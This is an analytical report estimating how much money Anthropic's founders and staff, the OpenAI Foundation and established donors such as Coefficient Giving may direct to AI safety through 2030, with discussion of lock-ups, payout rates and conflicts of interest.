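For now, whoever controls Anthropic's board will probably control the Fund's size. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Zinner explains that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders hold enough votes to choose the other three. The Trust's directors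 could therefore decide whether to enlarge the Fund. Anthropic has not announced who will choose the recipients. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Jack Clark, one of the founders, has the title of head of public benefit.

AI safety may get very little from the Fund. Anthropic said in the announcement that it keeps its research on AI safety and interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) in the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The Fund is for things the company can't easily do itself, and Anthropic suggested large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example was workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic also ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups that campaign for AI laws will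 probably get little.

The Fund could still pay for outside safety research, and a board mostly chosen by the Trust might want it to. But it has no announced safety programme and no date for its first payment. Until Anthropic announces such a programme, counting a tenth of the Fund's giving as AI safety money would be generous, and a cautious forecast should count none.

### Staff shares and the company's match

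Anthropic staff can pledge some of their shares to charity, and about half do, according to Canelakes. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. A $1 million pledge therefore results in $4 million for charity if it comes from a longer-serving employee and $2 million if it comes from a newer one.

The matching terms became less generous as the company grew. In *akrolsmir s shortform*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective giving, akrolsmir noticed that Anthropic's careers page offered a 1-to-1 match on up to 25 percent of an employee's equity grant, and remembered the match as 3-to-1 in early 2023. TechCrunch's figures imply an average of 2.3 matching shares for each one pledged, so about two-thirds of the pledged shares must come from staff on the older terms. Much of this money therefore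 belongs to people who joined when Anthropic was small, which matters for guessing what they will fund.

The match is expensive for the other shareholders. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed a large non-cash expense when it shared its finances with prospective investors. Pledges from newer staff receive a smaller match, so the total will probably grow more slowly unless the share price rises.

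The pool of staff pledges and matches is already far larger than some forecasters expected. It was worth about $76 billion at TechCrunch's price and $96 billion on 3 December. Ransohoff had assumed $60 billion, and Chuzeville $10.9 billion. Anthropic's higher value explains part of the gap, but only a small part of Chuzeville's error. Staff giving, which Chuzeville's yearly total omits, may be the earliest large source of new money.

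*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Their lock-up lasts up to 180 days, so it would end around 17 May if it runs from 18 November, the date of the final prospectus. It could end somewhat earlier, after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027.

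Many staff will probably use donor-advised funds (DAFs). Once a donor puts pledged shares in a DAF, they can't take them back. But a DAF has no minimum yearly payout, and a donor who expects the share price to keep rising has a reason to leave the shares there unsold.

Anthropic employees have shown signs of preferring to wait before selling shares. In February 2026, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, when investors valued it at $380 billion. Would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Waiting has paid off so far, as Anthropic's value has risen more than fivefold since then. Staff would delay grants if they took the same approach with their charitable accounts.

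The first large transfers will probably come in mid-2027, with some grants following within months and many more in 2028 and later. Staff giving probably won't change most nonprofits' budgets before the second half of 2027.

### The founders' 80 percent

The seven cofounders who made this pledge include the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are Anthropic's chief executive and president, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. The others are Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. The pledge covers only their personal Anthropic shares. Sataua valued it at about $79 billion at the last private share price before the listing. It was worth $112 billion at the offer price and about $162 billion on 3 December, roughly double its value in late October.

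The founders' 1.69 billion shares are about 9 percent of the company after the listing, below the 12 to 18 percent Ransohoff estimated. But the company's value has more than doubled since her essay, so the pledge is now worth well over the $90 billion she assumed.

This is the largest of the promises and has the least legal force. In its S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and says they are not legally binding. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They could use private foundations, donor-advised funds, direct gifts to charities or something else.

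The founders also have to wait longest. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, though it could end earlier, after Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results. Some of their shares become available after about 180 days, so they could make large gifts in the summer of 2027, but they can't give away most of what they have promised until about November. Chuzeville's assumption that their money becomes available in 2028 still looks reasonable.

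Founders of other companies often keep their shares to keep control, but Anthropic's founders have much less reason to do so. Sataua explains that they hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, held by an LLC they run together. Each founder remains a member of the LLC and helps decide how it votes as long as they keep 2 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing, so they could give away the other 98 percent.

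Lack of time is more likely to delay the founders' giving. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years because they are busy. All seven founders still work at Anthropic. But Callahan expects them to keep their promises eventually, since they will have far more money than they could sensibly spend or leave to their children.

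### How much would go to AI safety

None of the founders has published a breakdown of the causes they will support, and staff choose their own. Any estimate of the share going to AI safety has to rely on these people's statements, their giving so far and the behavior of similar donors.

In Chuzeville's very optimistic model of the founders' giving, nearly half of the money would go to AI safety if they gave away a tenth of their pool each year. People who have spent their careers on AI safety may well want to donate large sums to it.

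But the founders can also fund safety research through Anthropic, and they may feel that their company already covers AI safety and that their private money should go elsewhere. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI, and his reason was largely economic. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That argument supports giving to address poverty and lost jobs at least as much as giving to research on AI models.

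The founders' older interests are also broad. Pollard retells a story about Kaplan and Amodei sharing a car as doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Olson reports that in 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about his own donations, in which he compared the badness of an adult's death with that of an infant's. People who think about charity this way may fund AI safety, but they will first compare it with malaria nets and vaccines.

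Anthropic's own giving offers a little more evidence. Canelakes lists four company commitments that are separate from the Fund:

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs | $200 million |
| Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI | $150 million |
| Nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, through 2027 | $50 million |
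| Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards | $40 million |

Only the last item, 9 percent of the total, is clearly about reducing the dangers of AI, and it is political spending, which many counts of AI safety funding would exclude. A company has different reasons for giving than its employees do, and it may want goodwill from its neighbours and from workers worried about their jobs. Still, this list does not support the idea that half of Anthropic's charitable money will go to AI safety.

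Staff are a better prospect because many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good and has supported AI safety for years. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Dario Amodei, Clark and the researcher Amanda Askell have publicly promised to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The early employees who get the 3-to-1 match probably have the closest ties, since they joined when Anthropic was small and known mainly for its interest in safety.

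But effective altruists also give to other causes. Staff with little time may hand the decision to an adviser such as Coefficient Giving or GiveWell. GiveWell's top charities provide malaria treatments, bed nets, vaccines and nutritional supplements for children. Coefficient put only about a third of its 2025 giving into AI safety. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation would direct more of the money to AI, so the choice of adviser could affect AI safety funding as much as the donors' own views.

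Other charities will compete for the money. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped inspire effective altruism, told Pollard that the windfall was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Animal welfare groups also hope for a share. Some staff prefer to give to political campaigns. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates sympathetic to AI safety, according to Transformer. The sum is small but could grow quickly before the 2028 elections, and campaign donations don't pay for research or testing.

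A reasonable estimate of the share of founders' and staff giving that will go to AI safety is between a tenth and a third. The upper figure is the share that an experienced funder with similar views gives. Chuzeville's figure of nearly half is possible for some individuals, but the overall share would be that high only if most of the founders favoured AI safety over everything else they have said they care about.

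At the 3 December price, the founders' pledge, staff pledges and matches are worth $258 billion. If the donors gave away 5 percent a year, they would give $12.9 billion a year to all causes, and each percentage point that went to AI safety would be worth about $130 million. A tenth of the giving would bring AI safety $1.3 billion a year and a third would bring $4.3 billion, compared with Manifund's estimate of $1.85 billion for the whole field in 2026. These figures assume that all the shares are available, which won't be true before 2028.

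Using a single payout rate probably overstates the founders' giving and understates the staff's. If the founders gave 1.2 percent of their total wealth each year, as very rich Americans usually do, they would give about $2.4 billion. If the staff's donor-advised funds paid out 7 percent, the usual rate for private foundations, they would give $6.7 billion. If a third of each amount went to AI safety, the founders would supply about $0.8 billion a year and the staff about $2.2 billion.

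Staff are likely to be a more important source of new safety money than the seven founders, who are usually seen as the main source. Staff have less money to give, but it is likely to be available sooner, more of it will be in donor-advised funds (DAFs), where it can only go to charity, and the early employees who pledged most of it may care more about AI safety. For a forecaster, the most useful new fact about Anthropic's money would be how fast staff will pay out of their DAFs.

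### Whether donors will fund Anthropic's critics

Some of the nonprofits that could receive this money exist to check on companies like Anthropic, but the donors' wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. Even a well-meaning donor may find it hard to support work that would make their shares worth less.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more powerful models. The new version recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that many Anthropic employees are socially close to people in AI safety and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky himself cofounded the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving,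 and is married to Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei.

Critics also expect the money to favour some kinds of safety work over others. Transformer thinks groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or design practical rules for AI companies are well placed to receive it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, probably are not. Even without an order from anyone at Anthropic, projects that would stop the company's work will get little if hundreds of donors each pick safety projects that seem sensible to people who work at an AI company.

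It is hard to tell bias from honest disagreement here, because both lead to the same grants. Someone who believes that a careful company should build advanced AI will naturally prefer research that makes AI safer to a campaign that would stop it, and would probably refuse to fund PauseAI even without owning Anthropic shares. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of turning her organisation down because the funder serves Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient could have refused because it thought the campaign was a bad idea.

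This limits what the objection can show about individual donors, but a field that gets most of its money from people with similar views will still tend to miss what they miss, whatever their motives. Transformer makes this point about groupthink and notes that Coefficient has admitted a version of it. In October 2025, Coefficient wrote that it held too large a share of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Anthropic staff could help correct them, but only if they choose for themselves what to fund, because handing their money to Coefficient would increase its influence.

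There are good replies to the worry. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply criticised effective altruism, told Transformer that he mostly trusts Anthropic employees to keep their pledges and would be enthusiastic if they spent the money on improving their own industry, which they know well. But he also thought donors would struggle to resist commercial pressure unless the whole industry faced some form of accountability. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action also counts in the donors' favour, because the group wants tighter rules for AI companies, including Anthropic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Anthropic can support rules it already expects to meet while opposing ones that would force it to stop.

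Selling donated Anthropic shares would reduce a donor's conflict of interest more than good intentions would. Once a donor-advised fund has sold its Anthropic stock and bought index funds, a harsh report on the company wouldn't reduce the money available for future grants, though the donor may still work there and hold other shares.

Recipients can also protect themselves by refusing some donations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. In practice it has often been stricter. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from AI company staff when Transformer asked.

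A related worry is that charities will be less honest in order to please new donors. *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post about the expected windfall, warns against dishonest fundraising and against every organisation pitching Anthropic staff directly. The writer fears that this would damage the trust that keeps donors giving for years. A pooled fund with its own grantmakers would reduce the pressure on both charities and staff, but it would again concentrate decisions among fewer people.

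These rules affect both the field's independence and how much money it can take. METR's policy rules out most of the founders' money, since they are executives, and probably some staff donations. If other evaluators adopt similar rules, the organisations best placed to check on Anthropic will depend on governments and on donors with no ties to AI companies, while Anthropic money goes mainly to research, training and policy groups.

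## The OpenAI Foundation

Most of the known charitable money at OpenAI belongs to a single nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company and controls it. The Foundation's board decides how many shares to sell, how much to give and which causes to support, whereas hundreds of people at Anthropic will each decide when to give and to what. Outsiders can follow the Foundation's giving more easily than that of Anthropic's staff, but it could multiply or fall to very little if a few people changed their minds.

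The Foundation received its stake in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its ownership after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, set out the terms in *Built to benefit everyone*. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, founded in 2015, became the OpenAI Foundation. It kept control of the business and held shares worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of a company then worth $500 billion. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's value reaches a set milestone.

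### What the stake is worth now

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 gives a slightly higher value. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held OpenAI equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to OpenAI shares worth $26.8 billion on 31 December 2025. The rights are presumably the extra shares promised in the restructuring. They can't pay for grants until they become shares, so a forecast that ends in 2030 should leave them out.

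OpenAI's value has risen a lot since then. In its last completed fundraising round, in March 2026, it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, and it lowered its targets to $20 billion and a $1.25 trillion valuation. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that it had secured about $11 billion by early November. The round was still open on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

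Most forecasters value the Foundation's stake at 26 percent of OpenAI's latest valuation. This is probably too high, because OpenAI has sold many new shares since the restructuring. If the $852 billion valuation includes the money raised in March, and the Foundation received none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 22 percent. The table shows the stake's value at both percentages, in billions of dollars.

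| | OpenAI's value | Stake if still 26 percent | Stake after new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, restructuring | 500 | 130 | 130 |
| March 2026, last completed round | 852 | 222 | 190 |
| Round still open on 1 December 2026 | 1,250 | 325 | 274 |

The $190 billion figure is the safest one to use until OpenAI completes a round at the higher price, but even that could be too high. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. JBizNews' *OpenAI Lost Nearly $39 Billion Last Year* (2026) reports that audited accounts for 2025 show a loss of about $38.5 billion.

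OpenAI has not listed its shares. In June 2026 it had just filed confidentially for a listing, which it expected to complete that year. By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pushed the listing to 2027, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 but has not set a date. If the Foundation then faces a lock-up of about six months, it could start selling shares on the open market between July and December 2027.

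### From promises to grants

The Foundation made its largest promise at the time of the restructuring, when it committed $25 billion, with no end date, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. In December 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would give the money. In June 2026, the Foundation still said only that it would do so "in the years ahead".

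On 24 March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. This includes the first spending from the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would count some money twice.

Even $1 billion was a huge increase. The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024 (Almeida, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to 208 community organisations through the People-First AI Fund, which helps local nonprofits try out AI.

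Since the March promise, the Foundation has announced funding for a series of programmes. The table lists the main announcements, in millions of dollars.

| When in 2026 | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Remaining grants from the first People-First AI Fund | 9.5 |
| April | AI for Alzheimer's research | 100 |
| May | Research on the economic future | 250 |
| June | AI resilience, with grants still being finalised | over 130 |
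| September | Public datasets for health research | over 125 |
| October | Second People-First AI Fund, for 163 nonprofits | 50 |
| **Total** | | **about 665** |

The figures for the People-First AI Fund come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) gives the amounts for April and May, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the health data grants.

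The Foundation seems to have reached $1 billion of commitments well before its deadline. *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a 4 December news brief from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The brief attributes these figures to the tax filing, which can't be right because a filing for 2025 wouldn't cover grants approved in 2026. They more likely come from the Foundation itself.

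The figures are still believable. In September the Foundation had $815 million of commitments and had paid out nearly $200 million, so it needed to approve only another $185 million by December to reach $1 billion. The eight-month period would also have begun in early April, just after the March promise. But if "invest" meant paying money out, the Foundation is still some way short of the amount it promised by March 2027.

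The company has made a separate $1 billion promise that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September 2026, OpenAI offered $1 billion of subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, along with training and technical support, to organisations that protect essential services. This should not count as Foundation grants, because it comes from the company and much of it is discounted access to OpenAI's own products. Under a strict definition, it isn't AI safety funding either.

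### How much goes to model safety

Only one part of the AI resilience programme clearly fits a strict count of AI safety funding. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who moved to the Foundation to run the programme, divided it into four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

- **Biosecurity** covers preventing, detecting and responding to engineered pandemics. It includes protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments.
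- **Cybersecurity** focuses on organisations that can't afford to defend themselves against attackers who use AI.
- **Model safety** is about whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. The Foundation wants to support independent evaluators, ways to verify that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research.
- **Young people** covers research into how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

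The list has changed quickly. Taylor's March update named young people, biosecurity and model safety, but not cybersecurity. Zaremba described AI's economic effects as part of the wider resilience agenda, though the Foundation runs that work as a separate programme. Anyone forecasting "AI resilience" spending in 2030 can't assume the term will still cover the same areas.

The Foundation has not published how the $130 million is divided among the areas. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient put into AI safety in 2025, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. When Zaremba announced the grants, he said the Foundation would share details soon. In November, none of the ten latest headlines on its news page announced a list of the grants.

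A broad count of AI safety funding includes the Foundation's publicly disclosed $17.2 million grant to SecureBio, but a strict count does not. SecureBio is a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. The money should help it cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from fourteen days to three.

The total for AI resilience has probably grown since June. The Foundation's $1 billion of commitments is about $335 million more than the announcements in the table. If all of the difference went to AI resilience, the programme would have about $465 million, which makes Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 plausible. But some of the difference must have gone elsewhere, since in September the Foundation also announced work on weather forecasting for small farmers and on voice technology.

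Even at $465 million, an equal split would give model safety only about $116 million. A strict estimate of $30–120 million in commitments for 2026 is reasonable, though payments to safety researchers are probably lower.

Zaremba's explanation suggests that model safety may not become the largest area. He wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He still calls that work central, but now sees it as only one part of the problem. He told Heath, "There is no way to align fire." On this view, society has to build defences around a dangerous technology as well as make the technology safer, and those defences can be expensive.

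The Foundation's spending on model safety might also grow because Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026. He is an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, and he could argue for giving model safety a larger share. But he is one of several directors, and the Foundation has announced no change to its programmes since he joined.

### Why the stake does not turn into grants by itself

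A foundation with $190 billion could easily give away much more than $1 billion a year, but it has to raise the cash from its shares. It could sell some to private investors now, in the listing, or later on the stock market. It could also borrow against them. A loan lets it keep the shares, but it has to pay interest, and the lender may demand repayment or more collateral if OpenAI's value falls.

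The Foundation has paid out hundreds of millions of dollars without a public market for OpenAI's shares. The lack of a public market would matter more if the Foundation wanted to give several billion a year. OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion from private investors in autumn 2026, and a large sale by the Foundation would have competed for the same buyers.

The Foundation counts as a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations give away about 5 percent of their assets each year. For 2024 it filed a *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, a form for charities other than private foundations. If the rule applied to its holdings at the end of 2025, it would have to give away more than $8 billion a year. Its grants in 2025 came to about $1 for every $4,000 of assets, though this comparison is a little unfair because it had held the stake for only two months.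 Giving $1 billion a year would still amount to only about half a percent of $190 billion.

The Foundation's control of OpenAI gives it another reason to keep its shares. It could sell some of its stake without losing control, because it can appoint and remove the company's directors. But other investors may take a sale by the organisation in charge as a sign of trouble, which would lower the price of its remaining shares. After a listing, directors who know about unreleased models or results would also have to avoid selling at certain times.

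Not selling could also be the better choice if OpenAI keeps growing. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI argues that the Foundation can give more as the company succeeds, as long as the Foundation retains its equity and control. If the Foundation had sold a tenth of its stake at the $500 billion valuation, it would have missed a large gain on those shares by March 2026. The argument for waiting is weaker for AI safety than for most causes, because money that arrives after powerful AI systems are in use may come too late to make them safe.

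The Foundation could afford to give much more without reducing its wealth. At the March valuation, it would have to sell about 2.6 percent of its $190 billion stake each year to raise $5 billion a year. If OpenAI's value rose by 3 percent a year, the remaining shares would be worth slightly more than the whole stake was before.

Staffing may be a tighter limit. In March the Foundation was still looking for an executive director and had only just appointed the heads of its main programmes. It was still recruiting in August 2026. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the disease work, had overseen more than $500 million of grants at Coefficient Giving. If the Foundation gave away $5 billion a year, its annual grants would be about ten times that amount.

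### What $25 billion would mean each year

The $25 billion has no spending deadline, so its effect on AI safety funding in 2030 depends on how long the Foundation takes to spend it and how it divides the money. The table is based on equal yearly spending over 5, 10 or 20 years.

The Foundation's 2026 announcements give a rough guide to how the $25 billion will be divided between the two areas it covers. The Foundation announced $225 million for Alzheimer's and health data and $130 million for AI resilience, so resilience received about 37 percent of the total. The broad column includes all of that share as AI safety funding, and the strict column includes a quarter of it, assuming the four resilience areas receive equal amounts. Figures in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

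| Time to spend $25 billion | Both areas | Broad AI safety | Strict AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5,000 | 1,830 | 460 |
| 10 years | 2,500 | 915 | 230 |
| 20 years | 1,250 | 460 | 115 |

The largest safety figure is 16 times the smallest, although every row is based on the same $25 billion promise. The Foundation's announcements so far fit the 20-year row better than the 5-year row. It committed about $1 billion in eight months, but much of that went to economic research and community groups, which fall outside the $25 billion.

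The 10-year row is a sensible middle assumption for 2030. It allows for the Foundation to expand substantially as it hires people and gains access to cash. On a strict count, the Foundation would give around $230 million a year, making it an important funder but still smaller than Coefficient is today. On a broad count, it would give $915 million, close to what Coefficient plans to give in 2026.

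The Foundation could also promise more. The $25 billion is about 13 percent of a $190 billion stake, and the board might increase it after a successful listing. Some forecasts depend on this. Ransohoff's 10 percent payout would use up the whole commitment in about 14 months. Chuzeville's $3.17 billion a year for strict AI safety is nearly seven times the highest strict figure in the table, and the Foundation would have to give about $35 billion a year to reach it with the same division of grants. A forecaster who uses either model should say that it depends on new promises, a much larger safety share, or both.

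### Whether the Foundation is independent of OpenAI

The Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares, and nearly the same people sit on its board and OpenAI's. It wants to fund independent tests of AI models, which would include OpenAI's. If a test revealed a serious problem with an OpenAI model, the Foundation's assets could lose value. Anthropic employees who give through donor-advised funds (DAFs) face a similar conflict, but they can sell their shares without giving up control of a company.

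Some critics doubt that the Foundation is really a separate charity. Catherine Bracy, founder of the campaign group TechEquity, called it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", according to Granted, a company that helps organisations find grants. Don Howard, president of the James Irvine Foundation, described the OpenAI Foundation's first $40.5 million of grants as "an embarrassingly small amount" for an organisation with such resources. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that others in the nonprofit world worry it will set a precedent for a new kind of corporate philanthropy.

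The Foundation has partly answered Howard's complaint by committing about 25 times as much in 2026. Bracy's is harder to answer because a company can spend a lot on social responsibility and still choose only causes that suit it. Curing Alzheimer's and helping community groups use AI make OpenAI look good without putting any pressure on the company to behave differently.

OpenAI replies that the arrangement protects its mission. Taylor argues that the nonprofit's control keeps the company's purpose and commercial success advancing together. The Foundation's directors can also affect safety without making grants, since their safety and security committee can stop the release of a new model. But OpenAI's reply depends on the directors putting the mission ahead of the company's financial interests when the two conflict, and critics doubt that they would.

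The terms of individual grants are better evidence. The People-First grants are unrestricted, and recipients can choose any company's AI tools or none. SecureBio's grant pays only for its pathogen detection work and puts no limits on what anyone there can publish or say. A separate SecureBio team, with its own leadership and budget, evaluates AI models for biological risks. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, that team published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Foundation still went ahead with the grant.

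This is encouraging, but the Foundation was paying for work that doesn't involve judging OpenAI. A stronger test would be whether it renews a grant to a model safety group that has just published something damaging about the company. Nobody can check that until the Foundation publishes its model safety grants and has had time to renew some. Recipients may also soften their criticism without being asked, because they hope for another grant.

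The Foundation could reduce the conflict by letting someone else choose the grant recipients, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it gave $7.5 million to independent alignment research. Business Today (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute would run the programme through its existing grantmaking process. The Foundation could do the same with much larger sums. Nonprofits that refuse money from AI companies would still have to decide whether to accept a grant that was funded by OpenAI shares but awarded by a government body.

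## Established funders and new private donors

Anthropic's shareholders and the OpenAI Foundation have promised far more than they have paid out. In 2027, most AI safety groups will still rely on donors who were giving before either company planned a listing. Those donors have sharply sped up their giving. Several of them bought Anthropic shares when the company was new, so their money depends more on the AI boom than it appears to.

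### Coefficient Giving's jump in 2026

Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists were interested in the field. Its grants for AI risk were still only $64.1 million in 2021. The table gives the figures it has published since then, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
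| Technical AI safety team | 46 | 157 | no figure |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |

Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a few large decisions have a big effect on the yearly total. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for AI and other catastrophic risks date from 2026.

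Some of this money will pay for work in later years. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control AI models that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Those two grants total about $138 million, but only about $58 million a year. If the rest of the 2026 grants are similar, the field will spend much less than $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026, and Coefficient could commit less in 2027 without any of its grantees shrinking.

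In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. The organisation was short of staff, and he expected some teams to spend their time helping to start organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028, which takes far more work per dollar than giving existing grantees more. Six months later its AI giving was on course to triple. Since Berger did not foresee this increase at his own organisation, outsiders should be cautious about predicting funding in 2030.

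Coefficient tripled its AI giving partly by making decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for AI safety work. It also pressed its grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and higher salaries. These changes make the $1 billion more plausible, though Coefficient still calls staff time its main limit, and nobody can yet judge whether the faster grants are as good as the slower ones.

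Berger has also hinted that total giving in 2026 could be higher than outsiders expect. Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, repeats the estimate of $2 billion across all causes, but Berger said in the same late August interview that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as last year. If he meant all of 2025, Coefficient had passed $2 billion with four months of 2026 left. A total above $2 billion would leave more room for $1 billion of AI safety grants.

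Coefficient has signalled further growth in later years but has not published an amount. Berger's March letter describes preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028, and in September Coefficient said it would keep expanding as long as it found projects worth backing. Asked how big the organisation might become, Berger told Smith that "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

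### How much more Moskovitz and Tuna can give

Coefficient still depends on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures, supplied only about a fifth of the money that Coefficient directed in 2025. Coefficient's staff expected Good Ventures to provide about $1 billion for AI in 2026, in addition to other funders' money. That is more than half of what Manifund expects the whole field to receive. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna at a Stanford research centre. Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore cut the field's income in half by withdrawing their funding, though their record over the past decade makes that unlikely.

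Their wealth also limits further growth. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put it at $20 billion in November 2025. If Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient's $2 billion in 2026, the couple are giving away nearly a tenth of their wealth in a year, which very few billionaires have done. Tripling AI grants again in 2027 would bring them to $3 billion. If spending on other causes stayed the same, the couple would then be giving away about a fifth of their wealth a year.

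AI safety has to share this money with other causes that are growing just as fast. In July 2026, Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which had expected $175 million from it for the year. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says that GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and could approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient said its gift might be a one-off surge. The same could be true of its AI giving, since in both cases a very rich couple decided to give their money away faster.

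Good Ventures can probably keep AI safety funding near $1 billion a year until 2030, and could double it for a few years if its founders wanted to. Growth beyond that would have to come from other donors, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for them. In 2025 it expanded the team that works with outside donors from two people to ten, and it has since hired Joe Huston to oversee its advisory practice for major philanthropists.

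### Longview Philanthropy and other people's money

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, works mainly as an adviser. Its clients decide whether to make the grants it recommends and usually pay the recipients directly. Longview also runs a few funds, including one for AI safety, and its staff choose the recipients for these.

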